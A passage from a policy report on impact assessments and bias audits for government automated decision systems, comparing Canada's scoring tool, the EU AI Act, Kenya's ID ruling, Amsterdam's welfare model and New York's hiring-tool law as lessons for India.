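The directive covers any system that makes an administrative decision or helps an officer to make one. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes the example of software that matches data from several sources and presents the result to an officer. Samagra Vedika's matching of names and addresses would therefore need an assessment in Canada. A program that only applies a clear legal criterion, such as a minimum age, would not need one, so a program that only applied the rule that a family with a car is ineligible might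 not need one either.

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, in its version of May 2026, works like this:

1. At the start of the design phase, the department answers 65 questions about risk. They cover the project, the system, the algorithm, the type of decision, the impact on people and the data.
2. The answers earn points, with more points for greater risk. The total is the raw impact score, with a maximum of 169.
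3. The department answers another 41 questions about what it is doing to reduce the risks. They concern consultation, data quality, procedural fairness and privacy. The total is the mitigation score, with a maximum of 77.
4. If the mitigation score is at least 80% of its maximum, the tool deducts 15% from the raw impact score. Below 80%, it deducts nothing.
5. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, gives the impact level: Level I up to 25%, Level II from 26% to 50%, Level III from 51% to 75%, and Level IV above that.
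6. Before launch, the department completes the questionnaire again, to check that the answers describe the system it actually built. It then publishes the final results on a government website.

The level determines many of the department's duties. The main ones in the directive's 2023 text were these:

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | One expert | One expert | Two experts |
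| Notice to the people affected | None | Plain-language notice wherever the service is offered | The same, plus a published description of the system | As for Level III |
| Human decision | Not required | Not required | A human makes the final decision | As for Level III |
| Explanation | General, published | Individual, with each refusal | As for Level II | As for Level II |
| Approval to operate | None | None | The department's top official | The Treasury Board |

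A department could also satisfy the peer review duty by publishing the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. Canada has revised the directive since 2023, but the type of peer review and the extent of human involvement still depend on the system's impact level. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed extending notice to Level I and making departments record complaints and cases where staff override a system.

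### A worked example for ration cards

The following example is hypothetical, and all its scores are invented. A state food department plans software that will match cardholders with vehicle, property and employment records and cancel the cards of families who seem ineligible. Its answers to the risk questions produce these scores:

| Risk area | Maximum | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 13 |
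| System | 17 | 10 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 9 |
| Decision | 8 | 5 |
| Impact | 52 | 31 |
| Data | 55 | 28 |
| **Raw impact score** | **169** | **96** |

A score of 96 is 56.8% of the maximum, which is Level III. At the design stage the department earns 54 of the 77 mitigation points for its safeguards, or 70%, which is too low for a deduction. Over the next few months it consults cardholders' groups, adds an audit trail to the software and writes an appeal procedure. When it repeats the questionnaire before launch, it earns 62 mitigation points, or 80.5%, so the tool deducts 15% from the score of 96. That leaves 81.6 points, or 48.3% of the maximum, and the project drops to Level II, though with 61 mitigation points it would have stayed at Level III.

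Under the 2023 duties, the department must still find an outside reviewer, notify people and explain each refusal. But because it improved its consultation and record-keeping, it no longer needs its top official's approval, and no person has to check whether the car really belongs to the family or make the final decision to cancel a card. In a real case, Canada's immigration department, IRCC (2023), scored 52 for raw impact and 35 for mitigation on an earlier version of the questionnaire. That put its system at Level II, where decisions could be made "without direct human involvement".

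The credit has some merit because it gives departments a reason to take precautions early. It is also limited, since a project with a raw score of 60% or more can't fall below Level III. But consultation does not make a wrongful cancellation less serious for the family.

Adding up the points also lets low scores in some areas offset a high score in another. The decision and impact areas together carry 60 points, or 35.5% of the total, so a system with the worst possible answers in both and no points elsewhere would be at Level II. This is an extreme case, since real systems would nearly always get points for their data and algorithms too, but it shows how little weight harm to people has by itself. An Indian version could keep the questions but require a human decision, whatever the score, before anyone stops a person's food or pension.

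### The European assessment

Article 27 of the European Union's AI Act requires certain users of high-risk systems, mainly public bodies and private firms that provide public services, to carry out an unscored fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. These users must describe how, for how long and how often they will use the system, which groups it is likely to affect, and the specific risks of harm to those groups. They must also explain how humans will oversee the system and what they will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. They must then notify a regulator of the results.

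Canada assigns duties based on the department's answers, while Europe assigns most of them based on what the system is used for. Software that determines eligibility for public benefits is on the Act's high-risk list, so a welfare office can't avoid human oversight by scoring well on consultation. The European approach seems better for essential benefits, although it treats a small system much like a large one.

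The European duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, eleven days before Goswami's hearing, but amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed it. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the obligations for listed high-risk uses, which include benefits and policing, now take effect on 2 December 2027.

The amendments kept the assessment despite pressure to weaken or remove it, according to the *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) by the digital rights network European Digital Rights (EDRi). But the amendments let an organisation refer to its data protection impact assessment instead of repeating the material. EDRi worries that organisations could use this as a shortcut and assess only data protection risks. The concern is reasonable, because data that an office collected lawfully and stored safely can still lead to someone being wrongly refused food.

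### Kenya's Huduma card

The clearest case of a court stopping a government system for lack of a prior assessment comes from Kenya. The system was a digital identity scheme, not AI, and the missing assessment concerned data protection.

In 2018 Kenya's Parliament changed the law to create a national identity database, and in 2019 officials collected personal and biometric data across the country. The Data Protection Act came into force that November. Section 31 requires an assessment before any processing likely to create a high risk to people's rights. The assessment must describe the processing and its purpose, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks to people and the measures to address those risks. In November 2020 the interior minister nevertheless announced the rollout of the Huduma card, which drew on the database, and the Katiba Institute, an organisation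 that works on Kenya's constitution, went to court.

The main difficulty was the timing, because officials had collected the data before the Act existed. In *Republic v Mucheru*, Justice Ngaah of the High Court of Kenya held that the Act still applied. He reasoned that the State already had a constitutional duty to protect privacy, so section 31 placed no new burden on it. On 14 October 2021 he quashed the decision to roll out the cards and ordered the government to carry out the assessment before processing the data or rolling out the cards.

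By then the Kenyan government had spent about 10 billion shillings (roughly $90 million) and issued more than 10 million cards, according to Biometric Update's *Kenya's digital ID ruled illegal until data protection impact assessment completed*. An assessment in 2018 would have cost far less.

The ruling partly answers the Indian Chief Justice's point about expertise. The Kenyan judge had to decide only whether the law required an assessment and whether officials had done one, not whether the database was secure or the cards were a good idea. The Indian Supreme Court could enforce a similar duty without knowing anything about machine learning.

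But an Indian court would first need a duty to enforce, and India has no statute like Kenya's, which required an assessment before processing. Goswami could cite Justice Ngaah's view that the Kenyan statute only gave effect to an existing constitutional right, since India's Supreme Court recognised a right to privacy in 2017. That argument would only partly help him, because the judge still relied on section 31 of the statute for what officials had to do and when, and an Indian court would have to write those requirements itself.

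The order was also only procedural, and did not prevent the rollout once the government had completed an honest assessment. Nor did it stop the government from launching schemes before assessing them. In December 2023 the same court halted the successor scheme, Maisha Namba, for lack of an assessment, according to Biometric Update's *History repeats with Kenyan High Court blocking Maisha Namba*.

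### Do assessments work?

Much of the scepticism about impact assessments arises because agencies assess themselves. Telangana's IT department, which vouched for Samagra Vedika's accuracy, would presumably have done the same in a self-assessment and earned credit for it. The European version has the same weakness. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), from the Spanish consumer federation CECU, describes it as a self-assessment with few procedural requirements.

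Canada relies mainly on peer review to check a department's score. The reviewer must be a qualified outsider, such as an academic or an expert from another public body, and the department must publish the review or a plain-language summary before launch. In its template, the Government of Canada asks reviewers to confirm the impact level and state whether the department completed the assessment accurately. However, the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* requires review only at Levels II to IV, so a department that wrongly places its system at Level I also avoids the review that might have caught the mistake.

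The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that helps staff prioritise employment insurance claims give a raw impact score of 30. That score put the system at Level I, so the department did not have to use a peer reviewer or notify claimants. The rating may well be right, because officers do the recalculation when a claimant makes an inquiry. Outsiders can at least examine the department's answers in the assessment, which it had to publish. A central auditor could provide most of the missing oversight by rechecking a random sample of Level I ratings each year.

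Timing is a harder problem, because once an agency has signed a contract and announced a launch date, its officials have an incentive to find that the risks are manageable. Older kinds of assessment have also suffered from poor timing. *Impact assessment in governments*, a literature review by the Scottish Government, cites findings that officials in the EU, Germany, Sweden and the UK tended to start regulatory assessments late. Much of the literature also found that assessments were often minimal and did not achieve their aims. The review also covers environmental and health assessments, and it notes that academic journals tend to be more critical. Still, algorithmic assessments have no obvious protection against the same pressures.

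Canada tries to deal with this by requiring departments to get legal advice from the concept stage and complete a first assessment at the start of design. But they have to publish only the final results, just before launch, when acting on objections is expensive. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat itself listed the timing of release among the directive's problems in a consultation draft of its *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*. An Indian ministry could avoid this by publishing the first assessment with the invitation to tender.

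Requiring approval before deployment also helps, provided the approval comes from someone who doesn't want the system. In the 2023 text, only Level IV systems needed the consent of a body outside the department. Goswami's interim prayer would have required both the Centre and the states to complete an assessment before deploying any new high-risk system. Each government would have judged its own assessment, but one that skipped it would have risked contempt of court.

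The evidence on compliance is incomplete, but it suggests that compliance was uneven. Early in the scheme, Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* relayed a Globe and Mail report that departments had submitted only one assessment, from the Treasury Board itself. Compliance later improved somewhat. IRCC's *CIMM* (2023), a reply to a parliamentary committee, states that the immigration department alone had published seven assessments by December 2023. At least one of these was for tools that use no AI. During the third review of the directive, people whom the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat consulted still asked for stronger oversight, assessments that were better and easier to find, and a public register of systems. Without a register, nobody outside government can tell how many assessments are missing, which is a good argument for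 creating one first.

The legal force of a duty to assess matters. A Canadian department that ignores the directive faces whatever administrative measures the Treasury Board thinks appropriate. Kenya's duty was in a statute, so a small organisation could take the government to court over it, and the case stopped a national programme. Canada's questions are much more detailed than Kenya's, so India would do best to combine them with a statutory duty like Kenya's.

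Vendors can defeat an assessment by refusing to explain their products, as Telangana's experience with Posidex suggests. Under the Canadian directive, a department that uses proprietary software must keep a contractual right to access and test it for an audit, investigation or court case, and to let outsiders examine it. Indian governments could demand the same in future tenders, but would find it harder to add to contracts they have already signed.

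Under the Canadian tool, officials who don't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This makes sense for the mitigation questions, since a department should get no credit for a safeguard it can't describe. But for the risk questions, it lowers the impact score when officials lack information. A department whose vendor won't say whether the model uses people's caste or sex would look safer than one whose vendor admits that it does. An Indian questionnaire should give unanswered risk questions the highest score.

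### Was six weeks enough?

If the Court had granted Goswami's six-week deadline at the hearing, officials would have had until 24 September 2026 to publish assessments of all the existing systems he listed.

An older version of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* questionnaire has about 80 questions and, according to its start page, takes at least 35 minutes to complete. Other governments can adapt the tool for free, so India would not have had to design one from scratch. But the answers depend on work that takes much longer, including legal advice, consultation, tests of the data and, for most systems that seriously affect people, an outside review. Officials would have had to do this work for systems that nobody had yet listed. The Internet Freedom Foundation's tracker has well over a hundred facial recognition projects, and assessing those alone would have meant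 finishing more than two a day, including weekends.

No comparable government has tried to move this fast. Canada's directive exempted systems from before April 2020 unless departments later modified them significantly. When Canada added a few requirements in April 2023, it gave existing systems a year to comply. The EU has allowed much longer. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, written before the amendments passed, gives 2 August 2030 as the deadline for high-risk systems that public authorities already use. The Indian judiciary's own draft regulations would allow a year to review the courts' existing systems.

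These governments may have allowed too much time. The European deadline is six years after the Act came into force, and a family without a ration card can't wait that long. But long deadlines elsewhere don't make six weeks enough for full assessments across a country of India's size.

The Centre might have been able to complete a first screening of its systems in six weeks, since a department can usually tell from its files what a system decides, how many people it affects, what they stand to lose and how they can appeal. Officials could then have fully assessed the systems that can cut off food or pensions or lead to an arrest, perhaps within six months, before turning to the rest. States that run similar software could have shared much of the work. The Government of the Netherlands (2024) recommended something like this for municipalities that use the same algorithms, after piloting its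 rights assessment.

Rushing the full assessments could have left people worse off than waiting for them. With a six-week deadline, most departments would have copied their vendors' brochures and marked the difficult questions as unknown. A pensioner who challenged a decision in court would then have faced an official assessment rating the system low-risk.

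## Bias and accuracy audits

A bias audit checks whether a system's results or errors differ between groups of people. New York City requires bias audits of some hiring software, and its rules define one as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor", as quoted in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024).

Goswami's petition mentions bias and accuracy together, but a system can pass on one and fail on the other. An accuracy audit measures how often the system is wrong, and a bias audit checks whether its errors fall more heavily on some people than on others. Neither can determine whether the State should use the system at all. If police cameras correctly identified every protester at Jantar Mantar, whatever their caste or sex, the system would pass both audits, but Rahim's objection that no law permits it would still apply.

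### How auditors measure errors

Suppose that a program flags welfare recipients as ineligible. An auditor who knows the truth about each recipient can sort them into true positives (TP, ineligible people whom the program flags), false positives (FP, eligible people whom it flags), true negatives (TN, eligible people whom it leaves alone) and false negatives (FN, ineligible people whom it misses). The usual measures are simple fractions of these counts:

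| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Selection-rate ratio | one group's selection rate ÷ the highest group's selection rate | How evenly the program selects people, right or wrong |
| False positive rate | FP ÷ (FP + TN) | The share of eligible people whom it wrongly flags |
| False negative rate | FN ÷ (FN + TP) | The share of ineligible people whom it misses |
| Precision | TP ÷ (TP + FP) | The share of flags that are right |

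An error rate means little without its denominator. Telangana said that Samagra Vedika attaches a vehicle or house to the wrong person in fewer than 5% of cases, but outsiders cannot tell whether that is a share of the links the software makes or of the people who don't own the property. Suppose that a state has a million families without cars and that its software links 100,000 families to a car. A 5% error rate would mean 5,000 families wrongly linked if it is a share of the links, but 50,000 if it is a share of the families without cars.

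A department that investigates only the people its software flags can calculate precision, but not the false positive or false negative rate, because it doesn't learn whether the software was right about everyone else. To estimate those rates, officials also have to check a random sample of unflagged cases.

### Equal precision, unequal harm

In this hypothetical example, a state uses software to remove ineligible people from a pension scheme. Groups A and B each have 10,000 pensioners, but more people in Group A are ineligible.

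| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ineligible pensioners | 2,000 | 500 |
| Eligible pensioners | 8,000 | 9,500 |
| Removed | 1,500 | 375 |
| Rightly removed | 1,200 | 300 |
| Wrongly removed | 300 | 75 |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| False negative rate | 40% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 3.75% | 0.79% |

An eligible pensioner in Group A is almost five times as likely to lose the pension as one in Group B, even though a removal is equally likely to be correct in either group.

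The cause is the difference in base rates, meaning the share of each group that really is ineligible. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova set out the relationship in 2017. If *b* is the base rate, then

false positive rate = [*b* ÷ (1 − *b*)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × (1 − false negative rate).

The last two factors are the same for both groups here, but the first is 0.25 for Group A and about 0.053 for Group B, so the false positive rates must differ. All three measures can be equal across the groups only if the base rates are equal or the software makes no false accusations. To lower Group A's false positive rate to Group B's while keeping precision at 80%, the state would have to catch only about 13% of the ineligible people in Group A, instead of 60%.

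The selection-rate ratio can also mislead because it depends on which outcome the auditor counts. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb used by US employment regulators, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, a ratio of exactly 0.8. In the pension example, 85% of Group A and 96.25% of Group B keep their pensions, a ratio of 0.88, which passes. If the auditor compares the removal rates instead, 15% and 3.75%, the ratio is 0.25. Since most people in a welfare scheme keep their benefits, an audit that counts only those who keep them will nearly always look reassuring.

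For food and pensions, the false positive rate seems the most important measure, because it is the risk that an entitled person will be wrongly removed. It shouldn't be the only measure, because a state could equalise the rates by wrongly removing more people from Group B, which would help nobody. The base rates may also be wrong. If officials have always investigated Group A more thoroughly, they will have found more ineligible people there, even if ineligibility is no more common than in Group B.

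### Looking for ten people among 100,000

Base rates matter even more when the police scan a crowd. Suppose, again hypothetically, that 100,000 people walk past cameras and 10 of them are on a list of wanted persons. The system recognises 90% of wanted people and raises a false alarm for 0.1% of everyone else. It would produce about 9 true alerts and 100 false ones (0.1% of 99,990), so only about 8% of the alerts would be right, and an officer who stopped everyone it flagged would usually stop the wrong person. A vendor could still truthfully advertise that the system is correct about 99.9% of passers-by.

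So few of the alerts in this example are right because few of the people scanned are wanted, not because the software is faulty. If 1,000 of the 100,000 were wanted, the same system would produce 900 true alerts and 99 false ones, and 90% of its alerts would be right. Real results have been similar to the first case. When South Wales Police scanned crowds around the 2017 Champions League football final in Cardiff, the system raised 2,470 alerts, and 173 of them (7%) were correct.

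The Delhi Police reportedly identified 2,500 people with criminal records at Jantar Mantar. The base rate there may have been much higher, since a database of everyone with a police record is much larger than a list of wanted persons. But a larger database also gives the software more chances to find a false match for each face. Assessing the reported matches requires knowing how many of the 2,500 the police confirmed by some other means.

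### The threshold in Delhi, and tests on Indian faces

The Delhi Police treat a similarity score of 80% as a positive match. The score measures how alike the software finds two images, and each vendor has its own scale. It is not the probability that the images show the same person, so the 80% threshold does not show how often the police are wrong. In the 2022 reply that gave this figure, the police added that people with scores below 80% could still be investigated further if there was other evidence.

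In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union used Amazon's facial recognition software, at its default threshold of 80%, to compare photographs of every member of the US Congress with 25,000 police photographs. The software falsely matched 28 members. Amazon replied that police should use a threshold of 99%. Delhi's 80% threshold may be stricter or laxer than Amazon's, and only a test of the Delhi police's own software on local photographs could show which. The authorities have disclosed little about accuracy, and the figures are discouraging. The police told the Delhi High Court in 2018 that the system's accuracy in tracing missing children was about 2%, and a year later the Ministry of Women and Child Development put it below 1%. However, children's faces change quickly, and the software has presumably improved since then.

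Published tests on Indian faces mostly measure tasks other than identification, such as guessing sex or age. *Two-Face* (2021) reports how well commercial systems guessed the sex and age of people in a set of Indian photographs. On unaltered pictures, the accuracy of Face++, a Chinese system, differed by more than ten percentage points between men and women, Amazon's by less than four, and Microsoft's not at all. In *Breaking the Global North Stereotype* (2024), all five systems tested were worse at recognising the sex of women from the Global South than of women from the Global North. These results are a reason to test police systems, but they are not evidence that those systems misidentify Indian women.

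In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested identity matching by 189 face recognition algorithms. False positive rates varied by a factor of up to 100 between countries of birth. They were generally highest for people from East Asia and from East and West Africa, lowest for Eastern Europeans, and somewhat raised for South Asians. But "South Asian" is far too broad a category for an Indian audit. A system might do well on faces from Punjab and badly on faces from Nagaland, and a national average would hide the difference.

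Suitable photographs are also scarce. *IndicFairFace* (2026) introduces a set of faces balanced by state and sex. It describes earlier Indian face sets as small, old and limited to particular regions, and most public Indian datasets as skewed towards celebrities and city dwellers. A system tested on such photographs may still fail to recognise farm labourers in poor light.

### A police force's duty to check

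Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, took South Wales Police to court after its cameras scanned crowds he was in, once while he was shopping and once at a protest. The Court of Appeal of England and Wales decided *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* in his favour in August 2020. Part of the judgment concerned the Equality Act 2010, which requires public authorities to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination.

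The force argued that there was no clear evidence of bias in its software and that an officer checked every match before anyone acted on it. The judges held that the force had broken the law because it had never tried to find out, itself or through an independent check, whether the software was biased. They did not find that it was. The manufacturer had refused to disclose details of its training data on commercial grounds. The judges thought the refusal understandable, but it did not release the force from its own duty. They also thought an officer's check was not enough, since people make mistakes in recognising faces too.

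In 2023 Britain's National Physical Laboratory published tests of the software that South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police were using at the time. The laboratory found no statistically significant difference in accuracy by ethnicity or sex at a threshold of 0.6 or higher, but at lower settings the software falsely matched Black people more often than others. The same software can therefore pass or fail a bias audit depending on the threshold an officer sets, and an audit is worth little unless the police must keep to the threshold the auditors tested. Rahim's request for the Delhi Police's threshold is therefore important.

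The Court of Appeal also held that the law gave officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where, but it rejected Bridges' argument that the force's use of the cameras on him was disproportionate. An authority's use of a system can therefore be proportionate but still unlawful because the authority did not test it.

India has no equivalent of the Equality Act's general duty, so *Bridges* would be only persuasive there. The nearest Indian authority is probably *Lt. Col. Nitisha v. Union of India* (2021), in which the Supreme Court held that the army's criteria for giving women officers permanent posts were discriminatory in effect, even though the army had not meant to discriminate. If unequal effects can breach the Constitution, someone has to measure them, but the Court did not say that an authority must do so before anyone complains.

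### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019 Amsterdam set out to build Smart Check, welfare software that would treat people fairly, and it let outsiders examine the result. The software was meant to take over caseworkers' first screening of benefit applications and pick out those that deserved an investigation. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by the nonprofit newsroom Lighthouse Reports, describes a model that gave each application a risk score based on 15 characteristics, none of which was sex, nationality or ethnicity. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home.

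Amsterdam trained its welfare model on 3,400 past investigations, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The training data therefore contained any prejudices the investigators had. More than half of those cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people.

The first version gave these results:

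| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Precision | 60.4% | 66.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |

The model was slightly unfair to Dutch applicants when judged by precision, because a flag on one of them was more likely to be wrong, but very unfair to non-Dutch applicants when judged by the false positive rate. The two measures conflict for the same reason as in the pension example, which is that the groups were labelled as worth investigating at different rates. The figures imply that these rates were about 60% for the non-Dutch applicants in the data and about 47% for the Dutch.

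The city chose to equalise the last measure in the table, so that needless investigations would fall equally on each group. In training, it gave less weight to past cases where a non-Western applicant's file had deserved an investigation, and more weight to those where it had not. It did the reverse for Western applicants. This removed most of the gap between the groups on the test data. The city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register listed equal treatment among the advantages of the new approach.

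In 2023, the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 live applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with Dutch applicants and women now more likely to be wrongly flagged, women 22% more so than men. The model also flagged more people than the city had intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low for a population with far fewer suspicious cases than the training data, but this doesn't explain why the bias reversed. The city ended the pilot in November 2023, after spending roughly €500,000 plus €35,000 for a consultancy.

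Accounts of the pilot disagree on whether caseworkers still reviewed applications. Pulitzer Center describes a caseworker reviewing each one alongside the model, while Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers, which made it impossible to compare the two. The city had made such a comparison earlier and found that its caseworkers were themselves more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. When the pilot ended, caseworkers went back to assessing applicants as before. An audit of the software alone can't show whether people would be better off without it, so Indian audits should also test officials' own decisions. That would also be a fair way to examine Telangana's argument that in-person checks had led to corruption.

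The audit also missed bias against parents, because the city had not tested for it. Parents were more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and the correction for nationality made this worse. Hans de Zwart, an informal adviser to the city, warned that the correction might also leave bias against narrower groups, such as migrant women.

The city's advisory council of benefit recipients and their advocates had a more basic objection, which even a very low error rate would not have resolved. In March 2022 it wrote that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and that screening everyone was disproportionate. The city went ahead and learned from the pilot that the system didn't work. It could have saved much of the money by dropping the project when the council objected.

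### New York's hiring-tool law

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, makes audits compulsory but sets limited requirements for them. Employers who use certain automated tools to choose candidates must commission an independent audit of the tool every year, publish a summary, and notify candidates. The auditor must calculate the rate at which members of each group are selected, or score above the median, and the ratios between those rates. The groups are defined by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined.

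The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool. The required ratio is based on how many women advance, so it doesn't measure errors such as rejecting good candidates. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also don't specify whether the auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole hiring decision.

Few employers were found to have published audit reports or notices. For *Null Compliance* (2024), a study described in Consumer Reports' *New Research*, students searched the websites of 391 employers for up to half an hour each. Of the 267 with jobs open in the city, they found audit reports from 14 and notices from 12. This doesn't prove that the other employers broke the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or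 lets it overrule human judgment. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet any of these conditions. The study's title refers to this uncertainty.

The audits that did appear were often uninformative. Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 of them, in 44 reports. Just over half contained at least one ratio below 0.8. In 83%, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. If all the unknown applicants belonged to whichever group was being measured, 70% of the ratios could have fallen below 0.8. The researchers accept that this assumption is extreme, but the figure was still 28% when they assumed that the unknown applicants resembled the known ones. The law also allows artificial test data when there is too little real data, and one audit used scores from a random number generator, so its results provided no information about the tool.

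Enforcement was weak too. The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, found in December 2025 that the city agency had reviewed 32 published audits and identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 possible violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). They also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the right agency. The city agency has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

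An Indian rule could avoid many of these failures with simple requirements. Departments could post each audit on a central website and leave the old ones up, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend for employers. The rule could also require audits to use real data and report error rates and the number of people whose group was unknown. An audit may change nothing unless the rule also states which results would lead to a system's suspension, though that is harder to decide in advance.

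### Caste, religion, language and region

The New York categories of sex and race would miss much of the discrimination that matters in India. The *Working Document* (2020) from NITI Aayog, the central government's policy think tank, lists religion, race, caste and gender as grounds on which AI may be unfair. Article 15 of the Constitution similarly forbids the State to discriminate on the basis of religion, race, caste, sex or place of birth. Language is not on that list, but it may matter as much as any of the listed grounds for software that matches names.

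Samagra Vedika wrongly matched Syed Ali with Syed Hyder Ali. "Syed" is a common name among Hyderabad's Muslims, and clerks may spell an Urdu name several ways in English or Telugu. A program that allows for small spelling differences might therefore wrongly merge the records of two Muslims more often than those of two Hindus, though nobody has published a test of this. An auditor could test it without seeing the source code, by giving the program pairs of records known to belong to different people and comparing the false match rates for Urdu, Telugu and Hindi names.

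For most other questions, auditors need to know which group each person belongs to, and the department may not have that information. A scholarship office often knows that an applicant belongs to a Scheduled Caste, because some scholarships are reserved for members of these castes, but a police camera operator doesn't know the caste of passers-by. The categories officials record can also be too broad, since the Scheduled Castes include more than a thousand communities.

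Guessing people's caste or religion from their surnames is unreliable. "Kumar" and "Devi" reveal almost nothing about caste, partly because some families chose such names to conceal it. Surnames work better for religion, but the people this method misclassifies may be the same ones officials misclassify.

Collecting the data from everyone would create a different danger, because a government that knew the caste and religion of every pensioner or protester could use the information to discriminate. It would be safer to ask a random sample of people to volunteer this information to the auditor, who would link it to their results and give the department only totals. Amsterdam also shared only totals when journalists wanted to test Smart Check. Data protection law prevented the city from handing over individual records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself. But the journalists had to trust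 the city's figures, and the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results. An outside auditor with direct access to the records would be better.

Even then, error rates for small groups are hard to interpret. If a scheme has 40 members of one tribe and the software wrongly removes two of them, the 5% error rate could easily be due to chance. The auditor should still report both cases, with a warning about the small sample, because those two people may have lost their food.

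### The Telecommunication Engineering Centre's standard

India does have an official method for measuring bias. In 2023 the Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC), a technical body under the Centre's telecommunications department, published a voluntary standard for assessing and rating the fairness of AI systems. Governments as well as companies can use it to show their commitment to fairness, according to OpenGov Asia's *India Advancing Responsible AI*. TEC staff describe how it works in Agarwal, Kumar and Nene (2025), in *Enhancements for Developing a Comprehensive AI Fairness Assessment Standard*:

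1. The assessor fills in a questionnaire that rates the risk of bias as high, medium or low.
2. The assessor chooses measures of fairness suited to the system and sets a threshold for each.
3. The assessor tests the system in various scenarios and compares the results across groups.

The results produce a Bias Index for each characteristic, such as sex or caste, and a Fairness Score for the whole system, with a score near 1 meaning little bias. The formula for the score appears in Prakash, Prasad and Agarwal (2026), in *Nishpaksh*, which presents free software for applying the standard:

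Fairness Score = 1 − √(the average of the squared Bias Indexes).

A single score can conceal a serious bias on one characteristic. Suppose that a system has a Bias Index of 0 for sex, 0 for region and 0.3 for caste. Its Fairness Score is about 0.83, while on caste alone it would be 0.70. Adding more characteristics on which the system does well raises the score further without reducing the caste bias. If the department has no data on caste and leaves it out, the score is a perfect 1. *A Seven-Layer Model for Standardising AI Fairness Assessment* (2022) recommends the same two measures, but also recommends that auditors evaluate each characteristic separately. At a minimum, those separate results should be published.

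Agarwal and colleagues describe the Bias Index as a comparison with ideal values, but in the Nishpaksh software Prakash and colleagues calculate it as the distance from a baseline model that they call fair. In their published results on COMPAS, a US dataset about reoffending, this baseline has larger gaps between groups than the model they call racially biased, on all five measures reported. If the baseline is unfair, a system can score well by resembling it. Their ratio between groups is also the inverse of New York's, so the hiring tool that scores 0.8 there would score 1.25 in Nishpaksh. An official who knows only the four-fifths rule could misread that score.

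The standard mainly covers tabular data and models trained on labelled examples. It is a reasonable starting point for welfare software but a poor one for police cameras, because it lacks methods for testing images. Agarwal and colleagues propose adding these, among other extensions.

Under the standard, an organisation can certify its own system or bring in a third party. Telangana's unpublished sample checks show the risk of self-certification, but outside auditors are scarce. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) describes Indian fairness certification as at an early stage and in need of policy support. An auditor's independence also depends on who pays for the audit. One of the New York auditors gave each tool it examined a "pass" on various standards, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which it had failed a tool.

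CERT-In's security audits now cover bias and fairness, but the Comptroller and Auditor General may be a better choice for auditing systems that decide on benefits. The Constitution protects the Comptroller's independence from the government, and the office already audits both the Centre and the states. Its auditors reported in 2022 that the Aadhaar authority had cancelled more than 475,000 identity numbers as duplicates, and they did not need to build a biometric system to find this out. The office would need to hire statisticians for a bias audit, but that is easier than creating a new independent institution.

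### What "wherever feasible" would have allowed

Shrivastava reports that Goswami's interim prayer asked for an "independent bias or accuracy audit wherever feasible" for new high-risk systems. His prayer about existing systems apparently did not include the words "wherever feasible".

Treating new systems more leniently makes some sense. Officials can't count wrongful removals before a program is in use, and Smart Check passed the city's test on old data but failed on live applications. An audit may also be impossible for now because the department lacks group data or the vendor won't give access. An absolute requirement could block a useful system because officials can't get the data or access they need, or it could encourage audits that use random numbers.

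But the prayer doesn't specify who decides what is feasible. A department that signed a contract without audit rights could argue that the vendor had refused an audit, and benefit from its own carelessness. The judges in *Bridges* did not accept that excuse. The word "or" creates a second loophole, because a department could test overall accuracy without checking for differences between groups. A program that is right about 98% of pensioners could still be wrong about a fifth of the members of a small tribe.

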